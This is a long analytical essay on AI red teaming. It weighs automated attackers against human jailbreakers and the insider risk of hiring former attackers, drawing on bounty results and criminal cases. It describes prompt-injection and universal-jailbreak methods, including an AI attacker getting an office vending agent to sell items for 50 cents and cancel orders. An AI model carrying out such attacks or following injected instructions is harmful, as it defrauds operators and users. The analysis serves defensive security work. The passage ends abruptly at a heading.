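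Someone with a 13% chance of success on each try would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 13 independent tries. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so a person would probably need more tries to reach 84%, but GPT-Red also had several tries at each scenario before submitting its attack. Wallace and colleagues' other results suggest that these practice tries matter a great deal. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not trained specifically as an attacker, roughly matched the human figure when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

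OpenAI did not match the contest entrants and GPT-Red for time, computing power or pay. The entrants spread their efforts over 13 models, while GPT-Red concentrated on one target and could receive feedback that a person reading a chat window does not get, including how likely the target was to produce each word. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a company would find more flaws by spending the same budget on people or on computing.

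The result still suggests there will be less paid work for people who write prompt injections for scenarios that others set up. GPT-Red also worked outside the replica. After letting it practise on a simulation, OpenAI had it attack a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI's staff had chosen the target and all three goals.

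GPT-Red can also find new kinds of attack, so people are no longer the only ones who can. According to OpenAI, an early version discovered a class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. People still find new attacks as well. Wallace and colleagues note that another group of researchers independently discovered the same class at about the same time.

### Why OpenAI still uses human testers

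OpenAI built GPT-Red because human exercises take a long time to organise and cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. The company still plans to keep using internal and external human testers. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it has not explored. In the replica, GPT-Red started with a scenario, a goal and a place to put its attack, all of which a human red teamer may have to work out.

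GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, on images, and on jailbreaks. The lighter training on jailbreaks may explain a result in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model OpenAI trained against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injections much better than earlier models, but its strongest version, Sol, did only about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test of jailbreaks. The test used attacks from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises and covered the model alone, without the filters used in the public product.

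Another reason to keep human testers is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate on the replica fell below 4%. This shows that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker who uses different methods. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by rerunning the human attacks from the contest, none of which worked on GPT-5.6. But people had written those attacks for older models, and someone attacking GPT-5.6 today would see them fail and try something else.

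### Universal jailbreaks

OpenAI used expert humans and external testers as well as GPT-Red to look for universal jailbreaks. Its system card reports more than 700,000 A100 hours of automated searching, equivalent to running one A100, a common AI chip, for about 80 years.

According to the security company Penligent, the card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for computer crime in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute's researchers had earlier taken six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that an agent carries out in several steps.

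These cases are the best recent evidence that a company still needs skilled people, but they are not a controlled comparison. The institute's researchers may have used automated tools themselves, or known more about the safeguards than the public does. OpenAI's search may also have found many other jailbreaks, which the company could have fixed before the institute started. Even so, an enormous automated search left universal jailbreaks that outside experts could find in a working day. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it combined its newest automated attackers with internal and external jailbreak testing for a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

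*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides a more controlled test. The researchers assembled 67 basic jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500. The researchers tried them all on four leading models, using forbidden requests about computer crime and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

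| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok and 26 times as likely for Gemini. They were also more likely to work in several domains at once. But they did not reveal new kinds of weakness. The domains in which each model was weakest were nearly the same for the expert and the random search (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order). The expert did better mainly by sticking to techniques that tend to work.

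Random search is a weak baseline. A program that tracked which techniques had worked could probably learn many of the expert's preferences after a few hundred attempts. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which ruled out both GPT-Red's main method and the trial and error that human jailbreakers rely on. The study therefore measured how much an expert's knowledge of existing techniques helps, but it did not test people or machines at their best.

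The expert's knowledge helped most on the weaker models, where a company needed it least. Timm and colleagues estimate that random search could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, so a company with a model that weak can discover the problem without hiring anyone exceptional. On the two stronger models, the expert's choices had a higher average success rate than random ones, but none was a universal jailbreak. If a skilled attacker could find one on those models, it would probably be by adapting to the model's replies or inventing a technique, neither of which was allowed in this study.

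### People with tools and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* compared automated and manual attacks using data from Crucible, a free website where users try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break other rules. Dreadnode, a company that develops red-teaming software, runs the site and carried out the study. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. The automated attacks were mostly programs that users set up and ran, so their results also depended on people.

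In the study, users who took up a challenge eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases with automation and 47.6% without, counting each user's work on each challenge as one case. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The paper sometimes describes the 5.2% automation rate as a share of users, but it fits the share of cases better, since 347 of roughly 6,600 cases involved automation.

Users who automated were probably more skilled to begin with, and certainly more committed, than those who left after a few prompts. The researchers made this bias worse by labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who made a few attempts and gave up would normally count as a failure of the manual approach. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones.

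The choice of challenges is a less likely explanation for automation's higher success rate. The researchers note that people tend to automate the harder challenges, which would make automation look worse than it is. Automation also had the higher success rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, although some of those comparisons include only a handful of automated cases. On one of the hardest challenges, which drew 55,201 attempts, it barely helped, with a success rate of 6% compared with 4% by hand. Comparing the same users' results with and without automation would better show how much the tools contributed.

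People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. (The paper reports this as 5.2 times faster, but those two medians imply nearly eight times.) As the researchers acknowledge, few people would write a program to solve a puzzle that takes a minute by hand, so the manual times include many easy puzzles. A difference of ten minutes also matters little to a company that has weeks before a launch.

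The researchers recommend having people think of promising attacks and using programs to try out the variations. The advice is sensible, but their results do not establish it. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. People may have started mixing methods because they were stuck, so the lower rate may reflect harder problems rather than a worse approach.

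### Whether to hire people to direct the machines

Dreadnode has since automated some of the programming as well. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses from more than 45 types of attack, runs them and writes a report. They say it cuts weeks of work to hours. In a trial on Llama Scout, which Meta released in 2025, about 85% of its attacks succeeded without anyone writing code. The trial had no human testers for comparison, and success against an older model is weak evidence that the agent would succeed against the best-defended current ones. But if such agents work well, red teams have less reason to hire people for their ability to program attacks and more reason to hire people who know which attacks to ask for.

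The instructions people give affect what an automated attacker finds. Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real human red-teaming exercises and had an AI model adapt each to three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

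Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm, compared with 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The level of detail mattered less. The success rate was 18.3% for the broadest descriptions of the risk, 17.3% for the most specific, and 16.1% for those in between. Changing the type of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model.

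The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the others, because each set of instructions either included them or did not. With only five sets, the difference could come from something else about the exercises that used examples. All the main targets were open models, although Feffer and colleagues found similar patterns when they used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker and as a target.

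A person still decides what an automated attacker looks for, so a company that tells its attacker to look for physical harm should not take the results as evidence that its model is psychologically safe. But no people took part in the experiment, so it can't show that a skilled jailbreaker writes better instructions than a competent beginner. An AI model did the rewriting, and the broadest instructions worked best overall, which gives little reason to think the job always needs a specialist.

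Some evidence suggests that expert direction can help. Timm and colleagues' red teamer found far more universal jailbreaks than random selection did, despite having to spread 500 choices evenly over 23 basic strategies. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or some general guidance on strategy, so OpenAI has given it attacks that people devised and asked for variations. A person who finds one original attack can therefore contribute much more than before, because GPT-Red can turn it into thousands of tests.

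Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will lose their effectiveness as models improve. That forecast looks more accurate for prompt injection in prepared scenarios than for universal jailbreaks. A company with a strong automated attacker has little reason to hire people to write many variations of an attack or to check whether old attacks still work. It has more reason to hire people who can find universal jailbreaks in well-defended models, carry an attack through a long conversation, or notice ways to misuse a product that no test covers. It also needs people to check the results, because Microsoft's red team found AI models unreliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

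A recruiter could test for these abilities by giving each candidate the same automated attacker, target and computing budget, and then running the attacker again with standard instructions. The recruiter would count the serious flaws that the candidate found and the standard run missed. Some famous jailbreakers might do badly, especially those who work by intuition and write every prompt themselves, but others might do very well because they have spent years learning which failures are worth pursuing.

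A recruit who directs an in-house automated attacker also gets access to one of the company's most dangerous tools. A company that hires a former attacker for this work can't keep the risk small by limiting access, so it has to judge whether that person is likely to misuse the tool.

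## Whether past attacks predict betrayal by a recruit

Opponents of hiring former attackers can name several who took up security work or helped the police and then committed new crimes. But insider risk covers only crimes that betray the employer, such as selling its secrets, and not crimes like breaking into strangers' computers from home. So whether each case is evidence of insider risk depends on what access the person had and whether they could have committed the crime without it.

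### Three men who offended again

*Hacker, FBI informant, identity thief led many lives* (Gazarik, 2007) describes how Max Butler built a business in Silicon Valley finding weak spots in companies' computer security. He was also a confidential source for an FBI computer crime squad. In 2000, prosecutors charged him with hacking into computers used by national laboratories, Air Force bases and a NASA flight centre. SFGate's *FBI hacker agent arrested* (2007) reports that he received an 18-month sentence and left prison in October 2002.

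Less than three years later he was stealing credit card data. According to the charges described in the Justice Department's *"Iceman," Founder of Online Credit Card Theft Ring, Indicted* (2007), Butler broke into computers at financial institutions and card processors from about June 2005, sold tens of thousands of card numbers, and founded Cardersmarket, a website where thousands of card thieves and their customers met. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, according to eWeek's *Hacker Max Ray Butler Pleads Guilty*, and SC Media reported that a court sentenced him to 13 years in prison and ordered him to pay $27.5 million in restitution.

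Prison and a promising career had not reformed Butler. But his case provides little evidence about insider risk, because he attacked the banks from outside, partly from hotel rooms, and the charges mention no client or employer whose access he used. A company that had hired him to test its software in 2005 might have suffered only damage to its reputation when police arrested him.

Albert Gonzalez betrayed the U.S. Secret Service, which paid him as a confidential informant. The agency had arrested him for card fraud in 2003 and later discovered that, while working as its informant, he had masterminded the theft of more than 40 million card numbers from American retailers (U.S. Secret Service, 2009). American Banker's *TJX Hacker Gets 20 Years In Prison* reports that he earned $75,000 a year as an informant.

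He and his accomplices drove around looking for shops with insecure wireless networks and broke in through those, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Hacking Ring Sentenced for Massive Identity Thefts* (2010). He could have stolen the cards this way without being a Secret Service informant, but the job gave him information about investigations that he could not otherwise have leaked. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-informant charged with even bigger data theft this time* reports that he passed some of it to criminals, and the Taipei Times (2009) adds that he warned off at least one person.

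The arrangement may also have helped him by keeping him out of jail. IT World Canada reports that he was on pretrial release for an unrelated crime when he joined the hackers responsible for some of the later thefts. In March 2010 two judges gave him concurrent sentences of 20 years and of 20 years and a day. An AI company that recruits a former attacker has no such power over the recruit's freedom, but it could make a similar mistake if it told a tester which accounts its abuse team was watching.

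Barry Minkow's case is the most worrying of the three. In 1988 a court convicted him of using a carpet-cleaning company to run a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Fortune's *Barry Minkow, con man nonpareil, gets five more years* (2014) describes what followed. He left prison on parole in 1995, became pastor of a San Diego church in 1997, set up a company called the Fraud Discovery Institute in 2001, and published a bestselling book about his turnaround in 2005. In March 2011, while completing a film about his redemption in which he played himself, he pleaded guilty to a new fraud.

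The Justice Department's *Barry Minkow Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment on Stock Manipulation Conspiracy* (2011) explains how Minkow used his reputation. Someone had hired him to pressure the homebuilder Lennar into paying money that a former business partner was demanding. From January 2009, he published false claims about Lennar's accounts and managers. He then took false allegations to federal law enforcement agencies, which knew him as someone who uncovered frauds. After confirming that they had opened a criminal investigation, he used that knowledge to trade Lennar's securities. The judge ordered him to repay about $583.6 million.

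Few people can get a criminal investigation started and then find out that it has begun, but Minkow's role as a reformed fraudster let him do both. A tester who knew of a serious flaw in a listed company's AI product could try something similar by betting against the shares and then publishing the flaw.

The Justice Department's *Notorious Conman-Turned-Pastor Barry Minkow Sentenced To Five Years In Prison* says that Minkow had also stolen more than $3 million from his church by opening unauthorised bank accounts, forging signatures on cheques and keeping donations, including $75,000 that a widower gave for a hospital that did not exist. He used some of the church's money to found the Fraud Discovery Institute. The church knew he was a convicted fraudster when it gave him a second chance and enough control over its money to steal it, and he was convincing enough to keep his second chance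 and that control for years.

An employer who checked Minkow's record in 2008 would have found no new conviction in the 13 years since he left prison. Such a long gap normally counts in an applicant's favour, but it shows only that nobody has caught the person committing another crime.

### A contractor that learned of a record too late

A more recent case best fits opponents' fears. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, pleaded guilty in June 2015 to charges arising from several computer crimes. The Justice Department said Muneeb had stolen thousands of customers' card details from a cosmetics company's website, and both brothers had tried to gain secret access to State Department systems. Both later worked for Opexus, which hosts data for more than 45 government agencies.

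Opexus dismissed the twins in a remote meeting in February 2025 after learning of Sohaib's felony conviction, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Former federal contractor convicted of wiping dozens of US government databases*. The company did not cut off their access immediately. TechSpot reports that the deletions began within minutes and that Muneeb had wiped about 96 databases within hours, some containing investigation files and records of Freedom of Information Act requests. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of trafficking in passwords. Muneeb was then still awaiting trial.

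The twins could do this damage only because their jobs had given them accounts, whereas an outsider would first have had to break in. It also didn't take much skill. The Record reports that, according to prosecutors, Muneeb deleted a Department of Homeland Security database and one minute later asked an AI tool how to clear system logs.

The Opexus case is the clearest example here of convicted hackers harming an employer with the access it gave them, and it happened nearly ten years after their guilty pleas. A rule against hiring anyone with a computer crime conviction would have prevented it if Opexus had applied the rule before the twins started work. Opexus applied a similar rule after they had started, and their dismissal seems to have prompted the deletions.

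That makes it hard to say how much the brothers' past contributed to what happened. People without a record also take revenge when they lose their jobs, and almost any pair of angry administrators would have been dangerous if dismissed while they still had access to the databases. But most people who lose their jobs destroy nothing, and these two had already shown they would damage other people's systems when it suited them.

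### Insiders without a known record

Peter Williams seems to have had a background that reassures employers. Lawfare reports that he worked at Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s and rose to general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence company L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits, which are tools that use software flaws to get into computers and phones.

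Over three years, Williams stole eight exploit components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. A judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury items. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. It mentions no earlier conviction, though prosecutors would have had good reason to mention one.

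This case is the closest of these to what an AI company might fear from someone on its red team. Trenchant's exploits, like OpenAI's GPT-Red, were attack tools that their owner kept from the public, and a buyer could use them without the skill to make them. Yet a check for past offences would probably have found nothing. Zetter Zero Day, a computer security newsletter, reports that Williams blamed anxiety, burnout, years of depression and financial difficulties. He had reason to present himself sympathetically, but if his account is even partly true, the causes included problems that a criminal record would not show.

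Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, criminals who lock up an organisation's data and demand payment to release it. Five companies and charities hired DigitalMint to reduce their ransoms. Martino secretly told the gang BlackCat how much each client was willing to pay and how much its insurance would cover, and took a share of the proceeds. The five clients paid $75.3 million in 2023, including nearly $26.8 million from one nonprofit, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

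Only an insider could have committed this betrayal. It was also hard for the clients to notice, because they could watch Martino plead with the gang in the official chat while he used another channel to tell it to hold out for more. DigitalMint suspended him in April 2025, after the Justice Department told the company about its investigation. The last of the five payments had been made about a year and a half earlier.

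Martino also attacked companies directly, together with Kevin Martin, a colleague at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed the response to such attacks at another firm. They rented BlackCat's ransomware for 20% of whatever they collected. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* reports that one victim paid about $1.2 million, which would have left each man about $320,000 after the gang's cut. The three men's training may have helped them, but nothing in the official account suggests that they used their employers' access for these attacks. They resemble Butler, who also had a security career and attacked strangers from outside.

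Martin and Goldberg each received four years in prison. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* reports that Martino received 70 months. It mentions no earlier convictions, and DigitalMint says it ran background checks. Martino had worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and the cryptocurrency investigators TRM Labs.

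Martino should not be counted as someone with a clean past, though, because according to court records he was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. CyberScoop reports that the company said it had not known that he and Martin were involved in ransomware schemes before they joined. His past conduct might have predicted his betrayal very well if anyone had known about it. The background check missed it because it could find only what the authorities had already discovered.

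In a smaller case in 2022, an employee of HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, read confidential reports of flaws that outside researchers had found and sent the same flaws to the affected companies under the name "rzlr" to collect rewards. TechTarget reports that the employee contacted seven of HackerOne's customers. According to The Stack (2022), the employee had access to the reports for about 11 weeks, and HackerOne investigated after a customer doubted that two people had found the same flaw independently. Neither account mentions whether the employee had a record.

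The loss was probably small compared with those in the other cases, but an AI company could easily face the same problem. Even a tester with no talent for jailbreaking could, if given access, take jailbreaks from colleagues' reports and submit them to another company's bounty program, since attacks that work on one model often work on others.

A company that bought a jailbreak copied from another AI company's files might mistake it for an honest discovery. HackerOne's employee, by contrast, sent each flaw back to a company that already knew about it, which is why one company became suspicious.

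### Why a list of cases cannot give a rate

Adding cases to either list would not show whether past attacks predict betrayal. Suppose that 30% of insiders who betray an employer have a criminal record. A record is a warning sign if only 10% of honest employees have one, but it doesn't help an employer predict betrayal if 30% of them do too. News reports cover the betrayers but leave out the honest employees with a record, who are needed for the comparison.

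Randall Robinson described one such employee in a comment beneath Spafford's post for CERIAS. He recalled giving a well-known hacker, Len Rose, access to his systems to help with a network connection. Rose did the job well and suggested ways to improve security, an outcome that would not have made the news. Robinson argued that employers should judge each case on its merits, though his example is only one man's recollection.

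Besides newsworthiness, differences in monitoring and hiring can bias the evidence. Employers may watch people with a record more closely and so catch more of their misconduct, which makes former offenders look worse than they are. Employers also turn many former offenders away, which can make them look safer than they are, because a low number of betrayals by convicted hackers might show only that few companies hired them.

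Employers who hire former offenders presumably pick the most promising ones. If those recruits behave well, that is good evidence about carefully selected recruits, but a company that hired former attackers with less care could not expect the same result.

What a study counts as failure also matters. A former burglar arrested for a bar fight has reoffended, but may have been an excellent employee. A salesperson who stays in a job for years without trouble has proved reliable only in a post with few secrets to steal. Research on arrests or staff turnover is therefore of limited use to an AI company. The most useful study would compare people with and without a history of unauthorised attacks who had similar access to valuable systems, and count how many in each group misused it.

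### A screening example

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to join a red team and that 20 of them would misuse their access if they got it. Suppose also that a record check flags 6 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 applicants who would do no harm.

| Illustrative figures | Would misuse access | Would do no harm | Total | Share who would misuse access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 98 | 104 | 5.8% |
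| Not flagged | 14 | 882 | 896 | 1.6% |
| All applicants | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

In this example, past offences predict betrayal. A flagged applicant is about 3.7 times as likely as an unflagged one to misuse access. But about 94% of flagged applicants would do no harm, and 14 of the 20 dangerous applicants pass the check.

A company that rejected everyone with a flag would turn away 98 harmless people to avoid six dangerous ones. The chance that a recruit misuses access would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. That improvement is modest, and a company that stopped watching its staff because it thought it had solved the problem could end up worse off.

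The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how well a sign of it works. The odds that an applicant would misuse access start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The check flags 30% of dangerous applicants and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag triples the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of 3 in 52, or 5.8%. Better information about either percentage would change the answer, but a check for a rare kind of person will nearly always flag mostly harmless people.

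Insider risk also depends on how much harm a dishonest tester could do. The next table multiplies each group's chance of misuse by a figure for that harm at each access level. Both sets of figures are invented.

| Access level | Damage from one misuse | Expected loss, flagged recruit | Expected loss, unflagged recruit | Extra expected loss from the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | $20,000 | $1,150 | $310 | $840 |
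| Restricted or unreleased model | $1 million | $57,700 | $15,600 | $42,100 |
| Internal systems and staff knowledge | $50 million | $2.88 million | $0.78 million | $2.10 million |

The last column shows roughly how much more a flagged recruit's skill would have to be worth to justify hiring them over an equally available unflagged one. If the recruit can access only the public product, finding one additional serious jailbreak would probably be worth that much. With internal access, the flagged recruit would have to be worth about $2.1 million more, and the contests and bounty studies give no reason to expect a former attacker in particular to add that much value.

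Access affects the expected loss much more than the flag does. The expected loss from an unflagged recruit with internal access is about 13 times that from a flagged recruit who can reach only an unreleased model. A company has its priorities wrong if it spends weeks debating whether to let a banned jailbreaker test a new model but gives every new engineer the reports of unrepaired flaws.

The example assumes that a person is equally likely to misuse every level of access. Spafford, who likened hiring reformed hackers to employing train robbers as train guards, thought that valuable things would tempt former offenders too much. If he was right, the chance of misuse would rise with the access level, at least for some people, and the gap between flagged and unflagged recruits in the bottom row would be wider. But someone who works hard to get a senior job so they can steal will have made sure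 there is nothing to flag.

The damage figures are at least as uncertain as the probabilities. The Secret Service put the potential losses from Gonzalez's thefts at more than $21 billion, while American Banker, also citing law enforcement, reported an estimated cost of $200 million. The first figure covers what the thieves might have taken and the second is closer to what the victims lost, but they differ by a factor of about a hundred, which is more than any plausible difference in honesty between two groups of applicants.

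### Broken rules instead of criminal records

Most skilled jailbreakers would pass a criminal record check, so a company might instead flag the much larger group of people who have broken an AI product's terms of service. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it flags 12 of the 20 dangerous applicants and 500 of the 980 harmless ones. The flagged applicants would be only slightly riskier than the rest, with 2.3% misusing access compared with 1.6%. Rejecting them would exclude more than half of all applicants, probably including many of the best.

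A narrower flag than past rule-breaking could predict betrayal better. Minkow had lied to people for money and later lied to others for money. The Akhter twins had attacked other people's systems before they worked for Opexus. Butler's earlier and later crimes both involved breaking into networks. If this pattern holds more widely, what kind of act a person committed matters more than whether it broke a rule.

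By that reasoning, Trim's history of selling jailbroken access to Claude is a reason to expect him to sell whatever an employer showed him. Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks on principle, might instead publish one found at work. Nothing in Pliny's public record suggests a sale to criminals. Either betrayal could badly harm the company, but the warning signs and the losses would differ.

A public jailbreak also does most of its damage quickly and in the open, so the company can start work on a repair the same day. A method sold privately may stay in use for months before anyone notices, as Williams's thefts went on for three years. An employer choosing between the two risks might reasonably prefer the risk of a public jailbreak.

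Whether a person has kept earlier promises should count for more than whether they followed a website's terms, which people click through without reading. Gonzalez and Minkow deceived people who knew about their crimes and relied on them anyway. A jailbreaker who signed a confidentiality agreement and then leaked an unreleased model's weaknesses would have done something similar, even if the leak broke no criminal law.

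Past conduct is also less useful for predicting betrayals prompted by new events in a person's life. Williams said he had money troubles and was burnt out, and the deletions at Opexus followed a dismissal. An employer can learn about such events only after hiring someone, which is a reason to limit every tester's access and to close accounts before giving bad news.

The best evidence about a jailbreaker who has already worked under contract is how that work went. Pliny's past red-teaming clients, for example, know whether Pliny kept the findings private until they had fixed the flaws. An AI company considering Pliny for work on a restricted model would learn more from asking those clients than from counting the warnings on Pliny's accounts.

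## Bounties, contracts and jobs: access, screening and pay

Most skilled jailbreakers, unlike Pliny, have no former clients an AI company could ask for a reference. A company can still buy work from someone it knows little about if the arrangement gives them little to misuse. It can run an open contest, invite people to a bounty, hire a specialist firm, or offer an individual a contract or a job.

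| Arrangement | Access level | Screening | Pay | Who sees the findings | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Public product or a test copy with its safeguards on | Little or none | Prizes for a few, nothing for most | The organiser and its sponsors | Entrants go after whatever wins prizes |
| Invited bounty | Public product, or safeguards not yet released | Application form, past work | A reward for each accepted flaw | The company and the bounty platform | Good testers don't apply, or join and do nothing |
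| Outside firm | Restricted models, sometimes internal systems | The client checks the firm, and the firm checks its staff | A fee, whatever the result | The company and the firm | The client doesn't know who is doing the testing |
| Individual contract | Whatever the task needs | Interview, references, trial task | A fee or hourly rate | The company and the contractor | Access grows beyond the original task |
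| Staff job | Internal systems and staff knowledge | Full employment checks | A salary | The company | An insider misuses access |

AI companies publish detailed terms for contests and bounties but much less about individual contracts and red-team jobs, so the last two rows describe typical arrangements, not any one company's terms.

In a contest or bounty, someone who works for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. The company pays only for results, but it loses people who need a steady income. A tester whose discovery falls outside the rules may also be tempted to sell it to someone else. Contracts and salaries reduce that temptation, but the company has to commit before it has seen much of the person's work.

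### Anthropic's bounty on its safety filters

In August 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders money for universal jailbreaks. At the time, no technology company had a formal programme for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic published the results in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes in unusual detail how a company chose its testers and what it got for its money.

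The testers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by two prototype filters. One scanned what the user sent, and the other scanned Claude's answer as it appeared. Either filter could stop the exchange if it seemed to concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic received 800 applications. The form asked about jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers and six people it had found by other routes, 405 people in all. Only 183 became active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times.

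Each tester received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked. A method counted as universal only if it got answers to all ten. A grading model passed an answer if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model with no safety training. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the system to answer. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

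The testers sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic excluded 28 of them, mostly because they were invalid or about the wrong subject. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful tester reached six by combining several reports.

One report seemed to have answers to every question, but it depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filters. After a filter flagged an answer, the mistake let through up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the filter itself had worked. That is a fair judgement of the filter, but a criminal who found the mistake would still have got the answers.

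Anthropic estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It divided its logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each tester sent a query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Those testers may have exaggerated their hours, so Anthropic's headline figure is a more cautious "over 3,000".

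The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The seven specialists who attacked a prompt injection defence in the study described earlier cost about $139 an hour. A bounty is cheap mainly because the company pays nothing for most of the hours people put in.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but this offers limited reassurance. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, once every 1,570 hours on average, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Ten criminals working full time would put in 1,570 hours in about four weeks. The prototype was also so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which no company could impose on its customers. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some of their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

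### Who broke through in public

Anthropic then ran a challenge open to anyone from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its post on *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total. That count apparently leaves out anyone who failed the first question, since the post's chart shows all 339 passing it.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. The team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was nearly universal, while Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana used methods that were not universal. Anthropic offered no prizes until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.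 It eventually paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

Anthropic has not said whether any of the winners applied to the earlier bounty, so it is unclear whether its screening kept out people who could break its filters. The winners may have applied and been turned down, taken part and failed, or never heard of the bounty. Anthropic could settle the question by checking the five names against its list of applicants.

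Luck could also explain the different results. The two programmes together produced one universal jailbreak in about 8,420 hours. If it was equally likely to turn up in any of those hours, it had a 44% chance of turning up in the public programme.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Public entrants had eight questions on one subject, while the invited testers had ten across several. The public entrants also probably faced a later version of the filters, which refused far fewer harmless requests. They got the grader's verdict immediately and could keep trying, while the invited testers could usually resubmit a report only once. Anthropic concedes that this feedback made the challenge easier than a real attack. I expect the feedback mattered at least as much as who was allowed to take part.

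Some people also don't want to take part, whatever the screening process. According to Latent Space, Pliny turned down Anthropic's challenge. BT6, the collective Pliny leads with John V, is committed to "radical transparency", which is hard to reconcile with most companies' terms.

Later rounds relied more on people's records. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters the company had not yet released. Anthropic started with testers from the first bounty and took applications from other experienced people. When the round ended in May 2025, it moved them all to another invitation-only programme, for Claude Opus 4. Keeping the same testers lets a company see how they behave over several rounds, which is much better evidence than an application form.

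Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers of a later generation of filters made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak. The testing took only about a third as many hours as the first bounty, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it was then. The filters were also practical, refusing only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use.

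### What a written answer about ethics can show

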